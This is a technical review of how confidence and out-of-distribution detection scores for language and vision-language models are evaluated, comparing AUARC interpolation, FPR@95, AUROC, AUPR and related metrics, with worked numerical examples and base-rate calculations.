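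An accuracy-rejection curve shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as a system rejects more of its least confident ones. AUARC is the area under this curve. If there are few distinct confidences, the curve has few points, and the evaluator must choose how to join them. Linear interpolation draws straight lines between them, while stepwise interpolation holds the accuracy constant until the next point.

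The table gives averages over the four datasets for Qwen3-32B. Cost is the number of tokens relative to asking for the label alone. Merdjanovska and colleagues propose the method in the last row.

| Score | Share of the five most common values | Cost | AUROC | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share of four answers | 100% | 4.0× | 57.3% | 80.8% | 68.3% |
| Written confidence | 92% | 1.7× | 66.1% | 75.8% | 71.3% |
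| Written confidence, two best guesses | 93% | 2.3× | 68.9% | 75.7% | 73.1% |
| Mean of four written confidences | 45% | 6.8× | 67.8% | 74.1% | 73.4% |
| Token probability | 0% | 1.0× | 62.3% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Written digits weighted by probability | 1% | 1.7× | 67.0% | not reported | 73.6% |

Of the first five scores, the vote share has the best AUARC with linear interpolation and the worst with stepwise interpolation. For Claude, which had no token probabilities, the same change in interpolation moves the vote share from first to last among four scores.

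Much of this drop probably comes from the right-hand end of the curve, where accuracy is 100% by convention once the system has rejected everything. For example, suppose 75 of 100 answers have a unanimous vote, with 54 of them correct, and the other 25 have a vote share of 3/4, with 12 correct. Accuracy is 66% with no rejections and 72% after rejecting the 25, and there are no other useful thresholds. Linear interpolation draws a line from 72% to the conventional 100%, which gives an AUARC of 81.8%. Stepwise interpolation gives 70.5%. The gap between the two results is about as large as the published one.

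No system could achieve the accuracies on that last line, because the unanimous answers all have the same confidence, and rejecting some of them at random leaves the accuracy of the rest at about 72%. Breaking ties at random along the whole curve would give an AUARC of 71.2%, close to the stepwise value. On a ROC curve, accepting tied examples at random does produce the straight line across the tie, so linear interpolation is harder to justify for AUARC than for AUROC.

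Merdjanovska and colleagues state that stepwise interpolation is already the default for both AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, this is true only for the precision-recall curve. The documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* describes a sum over steps and warns that linear interpolation "can be too optimistic". For AUROC, the code in scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking* passes the points of the ROC curve to *auc*, a general area function that uses the trapezoidal rule, which joins the points with straight lines. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that several of the linear AUARC values they criticise were computed with this same function. If they computed their own AUROCs with scikit-learn's standard function, those values include no stepwise penalty for ties.

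### Weighting the written digits

Their remedy keeps the prompt for a written confidence but uses the probabilities behind each digit. If the model writes "95", it also gave some probability to other digits in both positions. The new score is the expected value of the number:

c = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d), with d running from 0 to 9

The probabilities below are invented to show how the formula works.

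| Answer | Written | Tens digit | Units digit | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 9 (98%), 8 (2%) | 5 (90%), 8 (10%) | 89.8 + 5.3 = 95.1 |
| B | 95 | 9 (60%), 8 (40%) | 5 (100%) | 86.0 + 5.0 = 91.0 |
| C | 90 | 9 (100%) | 0 (60%), 5 (40%) | 90.0 + 2.0 = 92.0 |

A and B no longer tie. B also drops below C, although the model wrote a higher number for B than for C. The method can therefore reverse an order as well as break ties.

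The formula is an approximation because the units probabilities apply only after the tens digit the model wrote. For B, the interface returns the units probabilities after a 9 but not after an 8. B's exact expected value depends on those missing probabilities and could be between 89.0 and 92.6, so B might rank above C. Computing the exact value would take another model run for each possible tens digit.

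On Qwen3-32B, the weighting increased the number of distinct values from at most 12 per dataset to at least 630. On SST-2, the user who wants 98% accuracy has to reject 28.1% of the sentences instead of 39.7%. Stepwise AUARC rose from 71.3% to 73.6%, but AUROC rose only from 66.1% to 67.0%. The larger gain in stepwise AUARC is expected because it penalises the ties that the weighting removes.

Removing ties does not guarantee a higher AUROC. Token probabilities have almost no ties, yet their AUROC of 62.3% is lower than that of the plain written confidence numbers. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, the AUROC of token probabilities fell to 52.9%, close to chance, while that of written confidence reached 65.9%. This may be because the model assigns a label very high probability once its reasoning has arrived at it, even if the reasoning is wrong.

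A score with very few values can also rank well. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) trained language models to add one of five phrases to an answer, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". They sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, turned the frequency of each answer into a calibrated probability, and fine-tuned the model on the matching phrases. On questions about social situations, a version of Llama with three billion parameters reached an AUROC of 78.4%, compared with 53.1% for a score based on average token probability and 60.1% for a method that compares 20 sampled answers. But five phrases allow only four thresholds that divide the answers into two groups, and the TPR could be far from 95% at all four.

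Kim and colleagues' OoD prompt would need a longer formula, because it asks for numbers such as 99.99 and 100.00. The method also assumes that the model writes each digit as a separate token. Even then, the softmax that follows could make many of the finer numbers equal again.

### Token and written confidence in multimodal models

*Instinct vs. Reflection* compares token probabilities with written confidence on multiple-choice questions about images. The token score is the probability of the chosen option's label, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options sum to one. On the three benchmarks where token probabilities did better for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, as described earlier, they also did better for all five open models tested. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, AUROC was 90.40% with token probabilities and 45.92% with written confidence.

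On MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic subjects, the comparison reverses for at least four of the open models. InternVL2.5-4B's written confidence had an AUROC of 77.71%, against 31.64% for its token probabilities. The token probabilities take more distinct values, but an AUROC this far below 50% means that they were usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) sampled six answers to each question from two models that accept text, images, audio and video. On visual questions, the vote share had an AUROC of 72.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, against 61.4% for the best of three kinds of written confidence. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, the best written confidence did slightly better than the vote share, with 70.5% against 67.6%. On audio questions, the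 AUROC of Gemini's vote share fell to 45.1%, so answers with more agreement tended to be slightly less accurate.

Six answers allow at most six vote shares, and questions with the same share get the same score. To separate tied questions, Ghinassi and colleagues weighted each vote by how well the model's reasoning matched the image, sound or video, which they measured with a separate model. On visual questions answered by Gemini, one such score had an AUROC of 73.2% overall but only 57.5% among questions with equal vote shares, so most of its ability to rank answers came from the votes.

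### Does the confidence depend on the image?

A confidence score with more distinct values is of little use for detecting out-of-distribution images if it varies for reasons unrelated to the image. Zhang tested this by blurring the part of each image relevant to the question and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. Across six models and three benchmarks, they hardly changed for 40% to 97% of the questions. The models still made some use of the images. In a test of Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 questions, blurring the relevant region had almost no effect for 41.5% of the questions, but blurring the whole image had almost no effect for only 6%.

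This problem occurred even when models were highly confident. Zhang shows six images that three models all misjudged with token probabilities above 0.99, and blurring the relevant region hardly changed the models' output. Written confidence was also a poor warning sign, since its correlation with sensitivity to the blur was close to zero for all six models on POPE.

Ghinassi and colleagues ran a different check by replacing each question's media with those of another question. A score for how well the answer matched the media had an AUROC 2.7 points higher with the original media than with the replacements. When they used this score to weight the votes, the difference shrank to 0.3 to 0.7 points, which was within chance variation.

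These results carry over to OoD detection only in part. In question answering, the text differs from item to item, so a model can be more confident on easy questions while making little use of the image. Kim and colleagues' basic prompt is the same for every image, so wording cannot explain why one image scores higher than another. A model that did not use the images would produce only ties or random differences, and its AUROC would be about 50%. This reasoning does not apply to Reflexive Guidance, whose second prompt contains names suggested for the particular image.

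The blur test would be easy to adapt. An evaluator could blur the listed object in an ID image until it was unrecognisable and see whether the detection score fell. If the score stayed high, the model was probably relying on the background.

### What extra values do to FPR@95 and AUROC

Suppose that a finer score only breaks ties and leaves the order of all other inputs unchanged. An evaluator could build one by ranking images by written confidence first and using token probability only between equal numbers. Let T be the share of all pairs of an ID and an OoD image that tied under the old score, and A_T the AUROC of the new score on those pairs alone. The tied pairs used to contribute T/2 to AUROC and now contribute T × A_T, so

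new AUROC = old AUROC + T × (A_T − 50%)

AUROC stays the same if the new distinctions are at chance (A_T = 50%) and falls if they are worse than chance. The table shows the formula's results for InternVL2-76B on the 25% sample, using the rates recovered earlier and two assumed values of A_T.

| OoD dataset | Tied pairs | AUROC as published | AUROC if A_T is 60% | AUROC if A_T is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
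| iNaturalist | 8.5% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 94.7% |
| NINCO | 49.4% | 72.3% | 77.2% | 67.3% |
| SSB-Hard | 66.7% | 62.4% | 69.1% | 55.7% |

FPR@95 can improve even when the scores contain no new information. Breaking ties at random would lower InternVL2-76B's expected FPR@95 on iNaturalist from 100% to about 21%, the same value that the straight-line rule gave earlier, and leave its expected AUROC unchanged. A perfect order within the rejected group would lower FPR@95 to 2.7%, while the worst possible order would leave it at 100%.

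The two measures also depend on different ties. InternVL2-76B accepts fewer than 95% of the ID images, so the 95% TPR threshold of a finer score would lie among the images it rejected, and the order of the accepted images would not affect FPR@95. But on SSB-Hard, about 97% of the tied pairs consist of two accepted images. A finer score that ranked those pairs well could raise AUROC by many points without improving FPR@95 over random tie-breaking.

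## From benchmark numbers to the errors of a working filter

On NINCO, one of the near-OoD datasets, GPT-4o had an FPR@95 of 22.30% and an AUROC of 92.08%. Suppose a user uses GPT-4o to filter 10,000 images, of which 100 (1%) are OoD and as hard to detect as NINCO's. Suppose also that the threshold accepts exactly 95% of the ID images and that GPT-4o gives an answer for every image, which makes it look better than it is.

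The filter then flags 5% of the 9,900 ID images, or 495. It accepts 22.3% of the 100 OoD images and flags the other 78. Only about 14% of its 573 flags are right, and the rest are images that show a listed class. If 20% of the images were OoD, most flags would be right.

| | 1% OoD | 20% OoD |
|---|---|---|
| OoD images flagged | 78 of 100 | 1,554 of 2,000 |
| ID images flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 400 of 8,000 |
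| Share of flags that are right | 13.6% | 79.5% |
| Share of accepted images that are ID | 99.8% | 94.5% |
| FPR@95 / AUROC | 22.30% / 92.08% | 22.30% / 92.08% |

The share of OoD images among all incoming images is the base rate, π. If F is the FPR@95, then

share of flags that are right = π(1 − F) / (π(1 − F) + 0.05(1 − π))

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) gives the corresponding formula for accepted images, (1 − π)TPR / ((1 − π)TPR + πFPR). Neither FPR@95 nor AUROC depends on π, because TPR and FPR do not. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can be overly optimistic when OoD inputs are rare. The AUROC is the same in both columns, but at 1% it is a much poorer guide to what the reviewer will find.

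When 1% of images are OOD, lowering the FPR@95 hardly helps the reviewer. Even with an FPR@95 of 0%, only 100 of 595 flags (17%) would be correct, because a filter with a 95% TPR still wrongly flags 495 ID images. For half the flags to be correct at GPT-4o's current FPR, the filter could flag only 78 ID images, which requires a TPR of 99.2%.

Such a filter can still be worthwhile. Compared with accepting every image, it prevents 78 misses but causes 495 false alarms, so it is worth using if a miss is more than 6.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. If 20% of the images are OoD, it is worth using if a miss is more than about a quarter as harmful as a false alarm.

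The share of OoD inputs in a benchmark is a poor guide to the share a working filter will see. OoD inputs often make up more than 50% of Franc and colleagues' test data, which they call unrealistically high. In Kim and colleagues' 25% sample the share is 90%, and at that share about 99% of the inputs GPT-4o flags as OoD would actually be OoD.

### A threshold set on other images

Researchers usually set the 95% threshold on the same ID test images they report results on, so the TPR is 95% by construction. A user has to set the threshold in advance on other labelled ID images, and the TPR on new images will differ from 95%.

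Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, describe the size of this difference. If a user sets the threshold on n ID images and scores do not tie, the share of future ID images that the filter flags follows a Beta distribution:

share flagged ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is 0.05(n + 1) rounded down

With 400 images, ℓ is 20. The true share has a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which is also the standard error of the TPR. In 95% of cases it lies between about 3.1% and 7.3%, so the user who expected 495 false alarms could get between about 300 and 725. Novello and colleagues checked the distribution with 53 separate sets of 10,000 house-number images and a target of 10%, and the results closely matched the prediction.

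A user who wants to be 95% sure of flagging at most 5% of ID images needs a margin. By the same distribution, the threshold must flag no more than 12 of the 400 images (3%), which lets more OoD images through. Novello and colleagues build a similar margin into the benchmark measures. Their "conformal" AUROC uses a corrected curve that, with 99% probability, does not understate the share of ID inputs flagged. For the softmax score with 200 ImageNet classes and near-OoD images, this correction lowered AUROC from 83.3% to 81.85%. The correction was similar for most detectors, so it affects claims about absolute performance more than rankings.

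None of this protects against a change in the ID images, because the Beta distribution applies only if the new images come from the same source as the 400. With a chat model, a reworded prompt or a model update can also change the scores, and the user would then have to set the threshold again. If the score takes only two values, there may be no threshold that gives a TPR near 95%.

Some evaluators tune the threshold to each OoD dataset, which a user cannot do for unknown inputs. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) compares thresholds for ODIN with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN, a set of house-number images, as OoD. With a threshold chosen to balance the two errors on SVHN, ODIN wrongly flags 18.5% of ID images and misses 18.5% of OoD images. With a threshold that flags 5% of ID images, it misses 50.9% of OoD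 images. With a threshold that balances the errors on CIFAR-100 instead, it flags 19.6% of ID images and misses 17.0% of SVHN images.

### When each measure is useful

FPR@95 suits a user who can tolerate 5% false alarms and wants to know what share of OoD inputs will get through. It describes one real setting of the filter, and the user can convert it into counts once they know the base rate. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports the same operating point as the share of OoD inputs detected at 5% false alarms. For GPT-4o on NINCO, that share would be 77.7%.

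The 95% TPR is a convention, and *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, calls it "one arbitrary threshold". A user who can tolerate a different share of rejected ID inputs needs the FPR at a different TPR. Papers can report several, as Kim and colleagues did with FPR@90 for Reflexive Guidance. For rare OoD inputs, FPR at 99% TPR would be more useful than at 90% or 95%, although estimating it takes many more ID images.

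FPR@95 also distinguishes less well between detectors than a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUGRC. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared 20 scores in 48 settings. On average, 4.1 scores were statistically tied for best in each setting by FPR@95, against 2.5 by AUGRC. The AUGRC winner was also in the top group by FPR@95 in 83% of the settings, so FPR@95 usually kept the same winner but tied more scores with it.

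AUROC is useful for comparing scores before anyone has chosen a threshold. The objection is that most of the area comes from thresholds nobody would use in a working filter. On NINCO, GPT-4o has an AUROC of 92.08 and an FPR of 22.3% at 95% TPR. The part of the area with at most 5% false alarms is a strip 0.05 high and at most 1 − 0.223 wide, so it contributes at most 3.9 of the 92.08 points.

In theory, the same score is best by both FPR@95 and AUROC. Franc and colleagues cite the Neyman–Pearson result that no score has a lower FPR at any TPR than the ratio of the ID density to the OoD density at x. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this ratio therefore optimises benchmark measures that depend only on the ROC curve. FPR@95 and AUROC can rank two detectors differently only because real scores fall short of this ratio, so a user has to decide which shortcomings matter.

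### Partial areas and precision

Partial AUROC measures only the relevant part of the curve. One version averages the TPR over all FPRs up to a limit. For GPT-4o on NINCO, the published numbers allow a rough calculation with a limit of 22.3%, the FPR at 95% TPR. Above this limit, the TPR is between 95% and 100%, so that part of the curve contributes between 73.8 and 77.7 points of AUROC. Dividing the remaining 14.4 to 18.3 points by the width of 22.3 gives a partial AUROC between 64% and 82%. The average TPR at the stricter thresholds is therefore much lower than the full AUROC of 92%. A user with a fixed tolerance for false alarms would instead limit the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged and average the share of OoD images correctly flagged. With a limit of 5%, that average is at most 77.7%.

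The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on the base rate. The published results do not give GPT-4o's whole curve, so the AUPR values in the next table are calculated as if the filter had only one threshold, the one at 95% TPR. The calculation sums precision in steps, as scikit-learn does.

| Measure for a filter with one threshold | 1% OoD | 20% OoD |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 86.4% | 86.4% |
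| AUPR, OoD positive | 10.8% | 66.3% |
| AUPR, ID positive | 99.7% | 93.7% |

Lu and colleagues recommend AUPR for imbalanced data and define it with ID as the positive class. When only 1% of images are OoD, that version is nearly useless, because a filter that accepts every image already gets 99%. Using OoD as the positive class makes the problem visible, but a value computed on a benchmark with 90% OoD images is a poor guide to how a filter will perform when 1% of its inputs are OoD. An evaluator can avoid this by computing precision from TPR and FPR at the base rate the user expects.

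### Which errors should count?

FPR@95 and AUROC also do not measure whether the accepted images have the right labels. GPT-4o classified 89.78% of the ID images correctly, so it would give wrong answers for about 1,012 of the 9,900 ID images. Even if all 495 false alarms were among these, the filter would still accept about 517 wrong answers, compared with 22 OoD images.

Zhu and colleagues want the filter to flag misclassified images. By their rule, it should keep a blurred, noisy or stylised image of a listed class only if the classifier still recognises it. They tested 45 classifiers on 8 datasets and found that the simple softmax score often matched or beat later methods. They conclude that the field may have overestimated its progress.

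One such supplement is the correct classification rate (CCR) at a fixed FPR. Yang and colleagues calculate it as a share of all ID images, which puts GPT-4o's CCR at an FPR of 22.3% between 84.8% and 89.8%, depending on how many wrong answers the filter catches. Franc and colleagues define it over only the accepted ID images, which gives 89.2% to 94.5%, but they object that this version ignores how many ID images the filter rejects.

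In an artificial example with known distributions, Franc and colleagues show that separating ID from OoD inputs can conflict with catching misclassifications. The best possible score for separating ID from OoD had an AUROC of 0.88 and an area under the CCR curve of 0.82. The best possible score for catching misclassifications had an AUROC of 0.76 and an area under the CCR curve of 0.86. An optimal filter needs a weighted sum of the two scores, which reached 0.88 and 0.86 with the weight tuned. Franc and colleagues propose reporting the error rate on accepted ID images, but only for detectors that meet both a minimum TPR and a maximum FPR. With a minimum TPR of 95%, GPT-4o would fail on NINCO if the maximum FPR were 20%, but would pass if it were 25%, with an error rate between 5.5% and 10.8%.

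The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. Risk is the error rate among accepted answers and coverage is the share of answers accepted, so a lower area is better. *Average of Pruning* (2023) lists AURC among the measures for detecting misclassification. Kim and colleagues report 1.9% for GPT-4o and 7.5% for InternVL2-76B, although the models' accuracies differ by only 1.5 points. These figures were computed on ID images alone, so they leave out the OoD images that a filter accepts. If those also count as errors, the GPT-4o filter's risk would be between 5.7% and 11.0% in the 1% case and between 10.7% and 15.7% in the 20% case.

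A benchmark's split into ID and OoD images may not match the one a user wants. Yang and colleagues found that about 15% of the test images in Tiny-ImageNet, a common OoD set for CIFAR-10, show CIFAR-10 classes such as dogs. After they moved these images to the ID group, ODIN's FPR@95 rose from 0.46% to 55.0% and its AUROC fell from 99.8% to 88.8%. Another method, MCD, had the lowest FPR@95 of three detectors before the change (0.01%) and the highest after it (68.6%). The detectors had probably earned their earlier scores by recognising which dataset an image came from.

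*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software agents in simulated tasks, includes a control for this kind of error. It applies the usual labels, which mark the time steps after a disturbance begins, to runs without any disturbance. One detector still had an AUROC of 81.2%, so its score must have differed between earlier and later steps for other reasons. When the benchmark compared matching time steps, the detector's overall AUROC was 53.9%.

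### The distance between scores

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every ID image scores 0.51 and every OoD image 0.50, AUROC is 100%, but a slightly misplaced threshold ruins the filter. Their Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC) averages the two error rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

AUTC = ½ ∫ [(1 − TPR(γ)) + FPR(γ)] dγ

Lower is better. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under TPR(γ) is the mean ID score and the area under FPR(γ) is the mean OoD score, so

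AUTC = ½ [1 − (mean ID score − mean OoD score)]

In the example with 0.51 and 0.50, AUTC is 49.5%, close to the 50% of a random detector. AUTC can also rank detectors differently from both AUROC and FPR@95. With CIFAR-10 as ID and Tiny-ImageNet as OoD, ODIN was better than SNGP, a network with a different kind of output layer, on AUROC (99.11% against 97.38%) and FPR@95 (4.30% against 14.11%), but SNGP was better on AUTC (26.42% against 33.57%). Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether a wider separation makes a detector more robust in use.

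For the detectors compared here, AUTC would mostly reward extreme scores. If all scores are exactly 0 or 1, the mean scores are the TPR t and the FPR f, and AUTC is (1 − t + f)/2, which is 1 − AUROC. InternVL2-76B would get an excellent 4.4% on iNaturalist, although it has no useful threshold at 95% TPR. MCM's scores for 100 classes all lie near 0.01, so its AUTC would be about 50% however well MCM ranks the images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes AUTC, and recommend also reporting both error rates at a fixed threshold.

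The newer *Bounded AUKS* (2026) also measures the separation between the two score distributions, but only over a range of thresholds derived from normal samples. This is closer to a user's situation, since users have ID images but seldom know what the OoD images will look like. For a two-valued score, however, the gap between the distributions is t − f at every threshold between the two values, so averaging over more thresholds adds no information beyond t and f.
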